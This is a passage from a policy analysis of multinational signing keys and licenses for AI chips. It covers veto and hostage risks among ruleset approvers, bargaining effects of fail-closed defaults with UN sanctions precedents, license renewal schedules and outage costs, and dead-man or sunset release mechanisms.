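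Spreading the keys across countries limits how much one government's order can do. When signing takes k of n keys, the group can still sign after losing any one country if no country holds more than n − k keys. No country can sign alone if none holds more than k − 1. Under a 3-of-5 rule both limits are two, so three countries are enough, holding two, two and one keys. Under a 4-of-5 rule each country can hold only one key, so five countries are needed. Military allies may count as one country for this purpose, since the same war could cut off all of them.

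### From volunteers to a state authority

A chip authority would have advantages over the organizations in these cases, because it could pay people to be on duty, keep several sites ready, and order a signer to attend. The association's trustees were members of a small election committee, and the root key's volunteers have other jobs. Even so, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve people on standby for the root key, and new holders took over two of the seven recovery shares in 2022 and 2024. Regular replacement like this keeps a group close to the one-year column of the table instead of the five-year column.

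Government bodies can also lose a quorum because vacancies go unfilled. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. That case didn't involve cryptography, and a government might fill the seats faster if a country's data centers were about to stop. But the lapse lasted five years, longer than any key-holding failure described here, and the formula for lost keys doesn't cover unfilled seats. A treaty body whose members must each appoint a signer could lose its quorum the same way. An authority's losses would also be less random than the cryptographers' because it would have enemies, whereas nobody was trying to sabotage the cryptographers' election.

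The root ceremony is a fair model for signing rulesets, which a group might do every month or quarter, but a poor one for licenses that nobody can sign in advance. A four-day delay was harmless to the root, but a license could expire in that time.

These cases also became public because something went wrong, and there is no public count of the organizations that have split a key and never had a problem. Banks and armed forces must have much experience with this, but most of it is secret. The root's run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems, because forty ceremonies in a row without a lapse would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% per ceremony.

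A new authority would be slow to collect better evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a signer's annual chance of losing a key is below 2%, it would need about 150 signer-years without a loss, which would take a group of five thirty years. Several generations of chips would be obsolete by then. Whoever sets the threshold will have to do so without knowing q, and with even less idea of c.

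## Who gains when a signer refuses

A signer with a working key may still refuse to use it. The formula for lost keys doesn't help predict refusals, because states usually refuse for a reason. A state may want to change the rules, win a concession on an unrelated matter, or stop other states' chips. What it can gain by refusing depends on what the chips do without its signature.

### New rulesets and lifetime extensions

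In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose a simple arrangement for a ruleset that several states control. A small number of major states or blocs act as approvers, and the manufacturer installs their public keys in each chip during assembly. A new ruleset needs every approver's signature and expires after perhaps three months. If the approvers cannot all agree on a replacement in time, a smaller number, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.

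Unanimity protects the approvers from one another. Without it, a majority could write rules that slowed the chips or models one state relied on, or threaten to do so until a leading AI developer shared its technology. Under k-of-n voting, a major state would therefore demand at least n − k + 1 votes, which would give it the same veto over new rulesets that it would have under unanimity. Aarne and Petrie still see a case for letting a majority check a state that is becoming too dominant, and think states might accept this if none could predict which state that would be. Smaller states could share a single seat.

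When every approver must agree to a change, rules change slowly and are hard to tighten, and adding approvers makes both problems worse. Any approver can block a new restriction, so the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

Without extensions, the expiry dates would also give each approving state much more power, because it could stop every chip in the agreement within three months by refusing to sign the next ruleset.

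### Hostages, freed chips and secret extensions

An approver could threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions from the others. For example, three weeks before the ruleset expires, it might announce that it will not sign the next one unless the others drop their tariffs. If the ruleset expired, its own chips would stop too, but it may be able to bear that better than the other approvers can. Lifetime extensions weaken the threat. If a single signature is enough for an extension, any other approver can keep all the chips running, and the dispute can continue without a deadline.

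The threat is more dangerous if the approving state has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. It can then refuse to sign without losing the use of its own chips, while its rivals' chips stop. An extension keeps the rivals' chips running but does not remove the state's advantage. The state can still veto every new ruleset, including one that would fix the flaw it found and one that would loosen the rules so that its rivals could catch up.

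In Aarne and Petrie's race model, if an open race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating when doing so gives it a better than 74% chance of winning. A state with the only unrestricted chips might well expect a better chance than that, and a state with the only working chips surely would. If cheating gave a state a 90% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 26% to deter it. The other approvers might want the power to expel a state that cheats, but they could use the same power to expel an honest state that disagreed with them.

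Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose researchers discover a new danger and every approving state signs a stricter ruleset. If one signature is enough for an extension, one of those states can secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centers. The chips there will accept the extension because they cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. That state then benefits from the other states' restraint while avoiding the stricter rules in those data centers.

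Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, which the approvers could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, though this again makes it easier for approvers to extract concessions by refusing to sign. With three approvers and a threshold of two, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.

Another option is to combine attestation with a block on returning to old rulesets. The weakness is again that a state could falsely claim to have lost chips. The other states would know how many chips had failed to report, but not whether those chips were really lost.

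The last remedy is to make it impossible to sign two conflicting messages. Each approver would keep its private key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbered or dated everything it signed. After signing a new ruleset, the device would not sign an extension of the old one. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains part of the difficulty. A signature proves that a state signed something, but proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Backup keys make this harder. If a state stores copies at four sites in case of fire, all four devices must share one record of what they have signed, and the state may also hold a fifth copy that nobody else knows about.

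### Choosing the extension threshold

Suppose an extension needs signatures from e of n approvers. Blocking an extension takes n − e + 1 refusals, and signing one secretly takes e approvers. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing e to make one abuse harder makes the other easier by the same amount.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures for an extension (e) | Refusals needed to block it | Approvers needed to extend secretly |
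|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Adding approvers raises the total, but slowly. Going from three approvers to five lets both numbers rise from two to three, but it also gives two more states a veto over new rules.

An even split can be the worst choice if some approvers are allies. If three of five approvers always act together and the threshold e is three, the alliance can both extend old rules in secret and stop everyone's chips. Lowering the threshold to two removes only its power to stop the chips, while raising it to four removes only its power to extend the rules. To choose a threshold, negotiators would need to guess which states will still be allies in ten years.

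The approvers would also need to decide which abuse they fear more. A secret extension lets some data centers run under old rules, while a successful blockade stops every chip in the agreement. If attestation works well and few chips are missing, a low threshold seems better, because a secret extension would soon be discovered. If a new rule forbids something so dangerous that a single data center could cause a disaster, the approvers have more reason to accept a high threshold and its risk of blackmail.

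### What a refusal is worth

A state can benefit from the power to stop chips without ever using it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a method for predicting how two parties will divide the benefits of an agreement. The predicted division is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus what it would have had if the talks failed.

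Suppose states A and B are negotiating the next ruleset. Agreement is worth 20 in total, which they can divide however they like through the terms of the rules or side payments. If the talks fail, the chips stop, and A loses 2 while B loses 10, perhaps because B runs much more of its economy on them. An equal division would leave A 12 better off than a stoppage and B 20 better off, so the product of their gains would be 12 × 20 = 240. If A gets 14 and B gets 6, each gains 16, and the product is 16 × 16 = 256. This is the largest possible product, because the two gains always add up to 32 and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

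If the chips kept running and both states got zero without an agreement, the method would give each state 10. The fail-closed default therefore moves 4 from B to A, although they reach agreement in both cases and no chip ever stops. In general, A receives (20 + B's cost − A's cost) / 2. The table applies this formula to other cases, with invented figures.

| If the talks fail | Effect on A | Effect on B | A's share | B's share |
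|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chips fall back to a baseline ruleset | −0.2 | −1 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Chips stop | −2 | −10 | 14 | 6 |
| Chips stop, but B has ungoverned chips in reserve | −2 | −5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| B's chips stop, but A has freed its own | +5 | −10 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

The state that would suffer less from a stoppage has the advantage. It is likely to be a state that uses few governed chips, so a fail-closed ruleset is riskiest for the states furthest ahead in AI. They can protect themselves by keeping ungoverned chips in reserve, as B does in the fourth row, but an agreement to control AI chips is supposed to discourage such reserves.

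In the last row, A gains 5 from a stoppage because its rival falls behind. If A stood to gain more than 30, no deal would be possible, because B could offer at most 30 (the whole 20, plus another 10 to avoid its own loss) and A would do better by refusing to sign.

Nash's method assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose, and that they always reach an agreement when one would benefit them both. Governments bluff and misjudge one another, so real chips might stop even when the method predicts a deal. The method also covers only two parties, and three or more could form coalitions. It is a reasonable guide to which way a default pushes a negotiation, but its numbers are less reliable.

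### The Iran snapback

The United Nations Security Council has tried something similar with sanctions. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Ending a resolution that has no expiry date usually takes another resolution, which any of them can also veto. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this power to keep an old decision in force a "reverse veto".

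The reverse veto was an obstacle to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Council was to lift its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program, but some negotiators doubted that it would vote to bring them back if Iran broke the deal. They therefore changed the default. Under the "snapback" in Resolution 2231, if any state in the deal notified the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote.

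Galbraith argued that the power to end a resolution strengthens its holder's position in any later negotiation, even if nobody uses it. The example of A and B shows the same effect. Galbraith also expected states to use such powers rarely, since doing so could hurt them politically.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed in the Security Council. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a resolution to extend the relief failed by the same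 margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The September 19 draft to continue the sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto. The default still decided the outcome, because if restoring the sanctions had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it, and both had voted to continue the relief. The threat of sanctions did not produce a deal, which also shows the limits of Nash's method.

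The dispute then moved to whether the sanctions had returned at all. The UN Secretariat says they came back into force on September 27, 2025, but Russia and China deny that the snapback ever took effect. The European states and their supporters maintain that the committee that oversees the sanctions and its panel of experts returned with them, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organization that follows the Council's work. By June 2026 the disagreement had kept the committee from working normally, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

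In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend monitoring of these sanctions. The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The sanctions remain in force, as i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) points out, at least for governments that accept that they were reimposed. Russia and China could block the monitoring because it needed a vote to continue, but they could not block the sanctions, which would stay in force unless a vote ended them.

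A government that thinks a sanction is unlawful can ignore it, but a fail-closed chip stops working when its ruleset expires, regardless of what its owner's government thinks. A default built into hardware would therefore give the side it favors more bargaining power than a default written into a resolution, and states would have more reason to worry about it before they joined.

### The North Korea panel

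The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. The Council renewed it unanimously for 14 years. On March 28, 2024, 13 members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel's mandate ran out at the end of April.

In return for renewing the panel's mandate, Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). China wanted the panel to report less often and only after the sanctions committee had endorsed its findings. The United States, which had drafted the resolution, offered three concessions that did not satisfy Russia. It would keep the midterm report confidential, have the committee report to the Council every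 120 days instead of every 90, and add a statement that the Council was ready to review the sanctions within about a year.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* quotes South Korea's delegate as saying that the panel had "been taken hostage by one permanent member". Russia said it vetoed the extension because the sanctions were out of date and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and because the panel had become biased. The American delegate said Russia vetoed it because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations.

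If the American account is right, Russia resembled an approver who has freed its own chips. It gained from the panel's lapse itself, so the others had little to offer that was worth more. If Russia's account is right, this was closer to ordinary hostage-taking, because Russia blocked the panel to get a yearly vote on sanctions. Had the others agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions with a veto the following year. In either case, Russia could block the panel only because the panel had an expiry date. The sanctions had no such date, so Russia could not end them with a veto.

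Other states partly repaired the damage. In October 2024, 11 countries set up their own monitoring team, which had published two reports by August 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The old panel had reported twice a year, and some Council members seem to feel that the new team lacks its authority. Still, willing states can replace a panel because anyone can investigate and write a report, but they could not replace an expired ruleset if the chips required a signature from a state that refused to sign.

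### Commitments that bind only the state that makes them

Another way to avoid hostage-taking is to give no one power over other states' chips. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner places its own chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot remove the rules early. The chips can prove to others that the commitment exists. Two states could each agree to make such a commitment if the other did, without an outside body approving the rules.

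When a state refuses to renew its commitment, its own chips are freed from the restrictions, and no other state's chips stop working. The states could promise to renew well before each commitment runs out. If they made one-year commitments and renewed them three months early, a missed renewal would give the other states three months' warning. The commitments should also expire on the same day, or the state whose commitment ended first would have a head start.

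One state still has to commit first, because it would be hard to make chips enforce a promise of the form "I will commit if you do". Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the states take turns binding a few of their chips at a time, so that if one holds back, the other has given up little. But binding commitments don't help against a state that wants to leave and is willing to give notice. They replace the risk of a shutdown nobody wanted with the risk of an open race that begins on a known date.

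### In defense of the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite response, keeping the veto and treating it as an advantage. AI research could then continue only if every major state consented, while chips that serve customers would run on a baseline ruleset. They think this requirement might be justified because advanced AI might threaten human survival. They add that a group able to hold the system hostage could demand a fairer share of the benefits or higher safety standards.

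Easy extensions favor the approvers who are most willing to continue research. Suppose five approvers are ranked from the most willing to the most cautious. If an extension takes one signature, research continues under the current rules for as long as the most willing approver wants. If it takes three, the middle approver decides, and if it takes all five, the most cautious one does. Someone who believes that a few AI developers are imposing a serious risk on everyone else without asking them has good reason to want all five.

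But a state that wants time to catch up with its rivals will refuse to sign, just as one that fears a catastrophe will. Resolution 2231 at least required a state to claim that it believed another had broken the deal. Galbraith thought even that was barely enough protection against arbitrary use, and recommended that the Council usually require more in future. A treaty could require an approver to give reasons for a refusal, but somebody would have to judge them, and a court that could overrule the refusal would need a signing key of its own.

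The bargaining example also suggests that a veto most benefits states that would lose little from a stoppage, which are not necessarily the states most worried about AI. The consent of a few governments is also a poor substitute for the consent of everyone affected. Defenders of the veto can fairly reply that it is still broader than the consent of one government and the companies it regulates, but that argument supports having more approvers as much as it supports giving each of them a veto.

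The hardest problem is getting the leading states to join and stay. In the race model, a 74% chance of winning the race is enough to tempt a leading state to leave. If other approvers used their vetoes to extract concessions that cut the agreement's value to that state by a tenth, a 67% chance would be enough. If the state could make its own ungoverned chips, the vetoes would not stop it from using them.

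## License lengths, sunset clauses and automatic release

A longer license lets lawful owners keep using their chips during an outage, but it also gives more computing time to an owner whom the regulator has decided to stop. Timing can still narrow the dispute over whether chips should run or stop by default, because many faults take only hours or days to repair, while training a large model takes weeks or months.

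### Thirty-day licenses renewed halfway

Suppose every chip has a license that lasts 30 days by the calendar, and its owner replaces it with a fresh one after 15. Owners spread their renewal dates evenly, so at any moment the chips have between 15 and 30 days left. If the signers then fall silent, no chip stops before day 15. A third have stopped by day 20, and all by day 30. In general, if licenses last L days and owners renew them when R days remain, the share of chips that have stopped by day t of an outage is

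(t − R) / (L − R)

for any t between R and L.

Rental prices give a rough estimate of what idle chips cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put an H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, or about $71 a day, and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, at $9.52 an hour. A 20-day outage would leave the average chip idle for 0.83 days, because two-thirds of the chips would never stop. For 100,000 H100s, that outage would cost $5.9 million. A 30-day outage would cost $53 million, and each further day would add $7 million. For the same number of B200s, the 20-day outage would cost $19 million and the 30-day outage $171 million, with each further day adding $23 million. These estimates exclude losses to the owners' customers.

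Staggered dates can hurt a training run, which may need thousands of chips at once. If the dates vary within a cluster, the first chips stop just after day 15 and may halt the whole run. If every chip has the same date, the run continues for 22.5 days on average. So it makes sense to stagger dates between clusters but not within them.

### Renewing more often

Owners can get the same protection from a much shorter license if they renew it more often. A 16-day license renewed every day always has at least 15 days left, as does a 30-day license renewed every 15 days. With the shorter license, though, the regulator can stop any chip within 16 days instead of 30.

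The next table compares several schedules, with outage costs for 100,000 H100s. The last column is for a hypothetical project with 10,000 chips that renewed its licenses just before the regulator decided to stop it. Each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 40% utilization.

| License | Renewed | First chips stop | All have stopped | Cost of a 20-day outage | Operations the project could still perform |
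|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Halfway | Day 3.5 | Day 7 | $104 million | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 16 days | Daily | Day 15 | Day 16 | $32 million | 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 days | Halfway | Day 15 | Day 30 | $5.9 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | Daily | Day 29 | Day 30 | None | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 90 days | Halfway | Day 45 | Day 90 | None | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

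With a 90-day license, the project could finish a training run larger than GPT-4's, but with a seven-day license it would fall short of DeepSeek-V3's total training compute. The 16-day license guarantees at least 15 days of operation, but nearly all the chips stop together when the time runs out. A 20-day outage therefore loses five times as much computing time as it does with the 30-day license renewed halfway.

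For a given license length, daily renewal greatly helps lawful owners but barely helps a determined cheat, who would have renewed just before cheating anyway. It also requires a signing system that works every day, with its keys in constant use.

Website operators already leave a similar margin. Certbot, a popular program for obtaining web certificates, renews them with a third of their lifetime left, or half if they last less than ten days, according to EFF, the digital rights group that maintains it. A six-day certificate is therefore renewed about three days before it expires. That margin was much longer than the outage on May 8, 2026, when Let's Encrypt stopped all issuance for about two and a half hours after learning of a possible problem, as mySites.guru (2026) reported. Cloudflare, a web-services company, told its customers in *Certificate Issuance through Let's Encrypt unavailable*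 that existing certificates remained valid.

Let's Encrypt chose to stop signing while it investigated. A chip authority that suspected a thief had got into its equipment would want to be able to do the same, but it would hesitate if a pause of a few hours stopped every data center in the country.

### Power cuts, clocks and work counters

The figures above assume that chips stay switched on. In the firmware design that Petrie proposed in 2024, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. If it has no other license stored, a power cut during an outage stops it at once. If each chip had, for illustration, a 1% chance of losing power on any given day, about 14% of the chips would stop before day 15, and 45% would have stopped by day 20 instead of a third. Power cuts also tend to affect every chip in a building at once.

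Splitting the license in two helps a chip survive a power cut. An owner could hold two 15-day licenses for each chip, one in use and one in reserve, and request another whenever the chip starts on its reserve. As long as the power stays on, the chip still has between 15 and 30 days left. After a power cut, it starts its reserve license and has 15 days. A second cut stops it if the owner has not yet received another license.

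For this arrangement to work, the regulator would have to allow each lawful owner one spare license, because applying the proof-of-use rule that Petrie suggests to every license would leave owners with no reserve. Memory also limits how often a chip can accept licenses. If a chip has 100 spare bits of write-once memory and uses one for each license, it can accept a license only every 18 days over five years. Fifteen-day licenses would need 122 bits over the same period, plus one for each power cut.

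With the embedded off-switch, an owner could request a large allowance in advance, but the chip would lose it in a power cut because each restart requires a signed reply to a new random number. The days-long licenses that Petrie suggests for broken connections therefore help only chips that stay on.

It also matters whether a license expires on a set date or after a set number of cycles. When an outage begins, an owner with cycle-counted licenses can run only essential jobs on half the chips and leave the other half idle but powered. When the first half's licenses run out, the second half can take over, which roughly doubles how long the essential jobs can continue. With dated licenses, the idle chips' licenses would expire anyway. But smugglers can also stockpile cycle-counted licenses, since a license file that nobody has loaded could still be valid years later, after the regulator has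 changed its mind about the owner.

A dated license prevents this but needs a clock that the owner cannot change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping among its design requirements for reasons like this. An owner whose license is about to expire would want to slow the clock, but would want to speed it up if the chip's restrictions also ended on a set date, so designers would have to guard against both. If the clock stopped whenever the power failed, someone would have to send the chip the correct time in a signed message, and would become another signer.

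### Signing ahead

Signers who expect to be unavailable can sign in advance and release the results later. The staff who manage the DNS root key did this at a ceremony in April 2020, during the pandemic, where they signed keys for the last two quarters of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020).

Without a ceremony, computers that check the root's signatures would have begun to reject its answers in July, according to Domain Incite (2020), a news site about the domain name industry. The last resort was to remove the signatures from the root, which amounts to failing open. Domain Incite describes a high risk of widespread outages, because nobody could ensure that every network would make the change, and of fatally damaging trust in the whole system.

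Signing ahead had its own risk, because anyone who obtained the later signatures could have used them early. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, ranks signing for more than a quarter as more drastic than postponing the ceremony or moving it to the other site. He weighs the risk of being unable to meet against the risk of creating signatures that cover a long period. The staff therefore held back the later batches. They sent the second to Verisign, which signs the root zone day to day, at about the usual time (Pavez (2020), in *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign*), and planned to send the third about three months later. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says the extra material removed the need for another ceremony in 2020.

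A chip regulator could sign licenses in advance, because it knows each chip's ID and can choose the license numbers itself. It might sign nine monthly licenses for every chip, give one to the owner and leave the other eight with a custodian, who would release one each month. The chips could then keep running for nine months if the signing keys became unavailable. The custodian could not make new licenses, and a thief who stole the files could use them only on the chips they named. In an emergency, the regulator would tell the custodian to stop releasing a chip's licenses, and the chip would stop within about a month.

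The main weakness is that the custodian might take a bribe to release all eight licenses at once. Start dates in the licenses would prevent an owner from using them early, if the chip had a trustworthy clock. The custodian should also be independent of the regulator. IANA kept its own spare batches, which made sense when the danger was a travel ban but would have helped less if IANA itself had been shut down.

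### The shortening of web certificates

The web is shortening certificate lifetimes in stages. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set the schedule for the forum's member certificate authorities and browser makers. The limit for new certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Of the 30 certificate authorities that took part in the ballot, 25 voted for the change and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favor.

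Besides the familiar weakness of revocation, the ballot notes that a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued, and that this description becomes less likely to be accurate as time passes. The same is true of a chip license. The regulator may know that a chip is in a particular data center when it signs the license, but a month later it may only be assuming that the chip is still there.

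The ballot sets a separate limit on how long an authority may rely on an old check that the applicant controls a website. That limit will fall from 398 days to 10. A chip regulator could also put renewals and inspections on different schedules, for example by renewing licenses automatically every day but inspecting the data center only twice a year. Frequent renewal would then not require frequent paperwork, although the license would be only as trustworthy as the last inspection.

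The gradual schedule may be the most useful part for chips. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days for its first certificates because that was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand, and it is comfortable with shorter lifetimes now that automation is common. A new chip authority might start with 90-day licenses while its staff and its customers' software are untested, then shorten them. Enforcement would then be slowest in the first years, which is a poor tradeoff for anyone who thinks those years are the most dangerous.

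License lifetimes can also vary with risk. Certificates for numerical internet addresses must use the six-day lifetime because, McPherrin explains, addresses change hands more readily than domain names. A regulator could similarly give long licenses to chips in inspected data centers and short ones to chips in places where chips tend to disappear.

### Stopping on silence

No license length protects against a permanent loss of keys. A designer who wants to plan for that has to decide what a chip should do after a long period without a new license.

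The first kind of dead-man default stops the chip, as the licensing schemes above do. A group of signers large enough to block a license can trigger it on purpose, and so can a saboteur who keeps that many signers offline until the licenses expire. The chip's owner can also trigger it, but then loses the use of the chip.

Time-lock cryptography, which hides a message until a certain time has passed, offers a way to supply future licenses without a custodian. In the best-known method, the sender multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N, picks a starting number x, and hides the message with a key derived from

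x<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod N

Anyone else has to square x, divide by N, keep the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The sender can take a shortcut by using the secret primes to replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one.

A regulator could give an owner nine time-locked licenses, each hard enough to unlock that the owner could not open it before its month. The locks would prevent the owner from using all nine at once, without needing a clock in the chip. But the regulator could not take the licenses back, so for nine months it could not stop those chips in an emergency, just as if it had issued one nine-month license.

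The timing is also unreliable, because the lock requires a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed amount of time. If a puzzle takes one year on the fastest machine its designer knows of, a machine ten times faster solves it in about five weeks. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

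### Releasing on silence

The opposite dead-man default frees the chips when the signers have been silent for long enough. The signers would prepare a permanent license in advance and leave it in escrow with others, who may release it only under agreed conditions.

The chip cannot safely determine whether those conditions hold. Suppose a chip stops when its license expires, then removes its restrictions if it receives no signal for another 180 days. A smuggler could leave it switched on in a shielded room for 180 days and then use it without restriction. At the November price, this would cost about $12,700 in lost rent per H100. That may deter a business, but probably not a group that wants a secret cluster and can plan half a year ahead.

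A chip alone can't distinguish signers who refuse to issue licenses from signers who are gone, so people outside the data center would have to confirm the absence. For example, five institutions in different countries could each hold a share of the release message, with any four able to publish it. The signers would post a signed and dated public message every week, and the 180 days would begin only when these messages stopped. A regulator who refused licenses during an emergency would keep posting, so its refusal would not trigger the release.

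A deadlock among the signers is harder to classify. If one signer is enough to post the weekly message, a deadlock could keep every chip stopped indefinitely. If the message needs the same threshold as a license, a deadlock counts as silence, and a few signers who want to leave the agreement can free the chips by refusing to sign and waiting. Negotiators would have to choose between these risks when they write the rules.

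Someone other than a signer could trigger the release by silencing the signers for 180 days or by corrupting four of the five institutions. Silencing the signers for that long would be difficult, since the attack would be public and governments would have months to repair the damage. A shorter waiting period would help owners more but make this attack easier.

Time-lock cryptography cannot make a license's release depend on whether the signers have disappeared, because a puzzle opens on schedule either way. If the signers publish a puzzle containing the permanent license, they cannot withdraw it, even if they are still working when someone solves it. Some newer systems use a network of independent operators who publish a decryption key at each agreed time. These systems time the release more accurately but depend on another group of signers, who might also disappear.

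A milder version would lower the number of signatures required and leave the restrictions in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates and that approval could depend on other conditions. A group might therefore require three signatures out of five, but only two after six months of silence. An owner would gain nothing from disconnecting a chip, because someone would still have to sign. But after those six months a thief would also need only two keys, and under the earlier assumptions a thief is about 50 times as likely to obtain two keys in a year as three.

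### Ending on a fixed date

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a preset date unless somebody renews it. No published chip design appears to include one for operating licenses. The nearest equivalent is the binding commitment that Petrie and colleagues propose, which ends after a fixed period.

If nobody can renew the restriction, stopping the signers from signing achieves nothing, because the restriction will end on the same day anyway. Only someone who can tamper with the clock can bring that date forward. But a company or a state could prepare for it by buying chips cheaply just before the date and planning its largest run for the day after.

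A sunset clause that counts from each chip's manufacture would avoid releasing the whole fleet on a single date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. If a new generation launches every two years, a chip made at its own generation's launch could therefore stay useful for nearly six years. Chips released six years after manufacture would be too old for frontier development, although a large number of them might still be dangerous. The same delay makes the clause much less useful to lawful owners. If the signers disappeared when a chip was one year old, its owner would wait five years to use it again, and by then it would be nearly obsolete.

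A renewable sunset would let the regulator keep a restriction that was still needed. But it would also be another release on silence, because anyone who prevented the renewal would free the chips. The signers could reduce this risk by renewing years early. They would also have to make sure the renewal reached every chip, since an owner could block it. They could do this by putting the new end date inside each operating license. If every license moved the end date to four years from the day of issue, an owner who wanted to escape the restriction would have to go without licenses, and so without the use of the chip, for four years.

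Time-lock cryptography is better suited to a release on a fixed date than to one triggered by silence, because nobody needs to withdraw the message. The manufacturer could publish a time-locked permanent license when it sold the chips, and the chips would not need a clock. But the first person to solve the puzzle could free every chip that accepted the license, perhaps years early. That uncertainty is probably too large for a restriction that matters to national security.

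When a licensing law lapses under a sunset clause, the regulator may lose its authority to issue licenses. Fail-closed chips that aren't built to stop requiring licenses at that point would then shut down in the weeks after the restriction was supposed to end. The law should therefore require the regulator to sign permanent licenses before its authority expires, and to leave them with a custodian in case the regulator closes early.

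### When stopping is the better default

Stopping is the better default when the expected harm from someone exploiting silence is greater than the expected loss from outages that outlast the licenses. In symbols, a designer should choose it when

P<sub>open</sub> × H > P<sub>closed</sub> × C

Here P<sub>open</sub> is the yearly chance that someone exploits silence to cause a disaster if the chips fail open, and H is the harm. P<sub>closed</sub> is the yearly chance of an outage that outlasts the licenses if the chips fail closed, and C is the loss it causes.

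Whether chips keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed) when signers are unavailable changes who benefits from an outage, and therefore how often people cause one. Comparing the two defaults thus requires a separate estimate of outage frequency for each. Suppose a country has a million H100s and accidents cause an outage in 1% of years. If the chips fail closed, each sits idle for an average of 20 days, which costs $1.4 billion in rent. If they fail open, one outage in a thousand leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion. Counting only accidents, failing open seems better, with an expected cost of $10 million a year compared with $14 million for failing closed.

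Sabotage could make outages more likely. If chips keep running during an outage, people who want them unlocked might raise the yearly chance of one from 1% to 4%. If chips stop, rivals and blackmailers might raise it to 1.5%. The expected cost would then be $40 million for letting the chips run and $21 million for stopping them, which favors stopping. But if a hostile state were eager to shut down the country's data centers, the chance of an outage when chips are set to stop might be 6%. The expected cost of stopping would then be $85 million, and letting the chips run would be better. These probabilities and the trillion-dollar disaster are invented, but they show that the better default can depend on who is more determined to keep the signers from issuing licenses.

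The example also understates P<sub>open</sub> for owners beyond the reach of the law. They can cut a chip off from the signers by unplugging a cable, so the signers' reliability hardly matters. The example's comparison is more accurate for an owner whom inspectors can visit, because unplugging a chip is then risky.

License length also changes the calculation. A 15-day margin would have covered the two-and-a-half-hour interruption at Let's Encrypt and the four-day one at the root ceremony. Even a 45-day margin would not have covered the Merit Systems Protection Board's five years without a quorum. These few cases suggest that the first two weeks of protection provide most of the benefit, and that the remaining P<sub>closed</sub> comes mostly from long deadlocks, deliberate attacks and keys that nobody can recover.

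## Restarting chips after a permanent loss of keys

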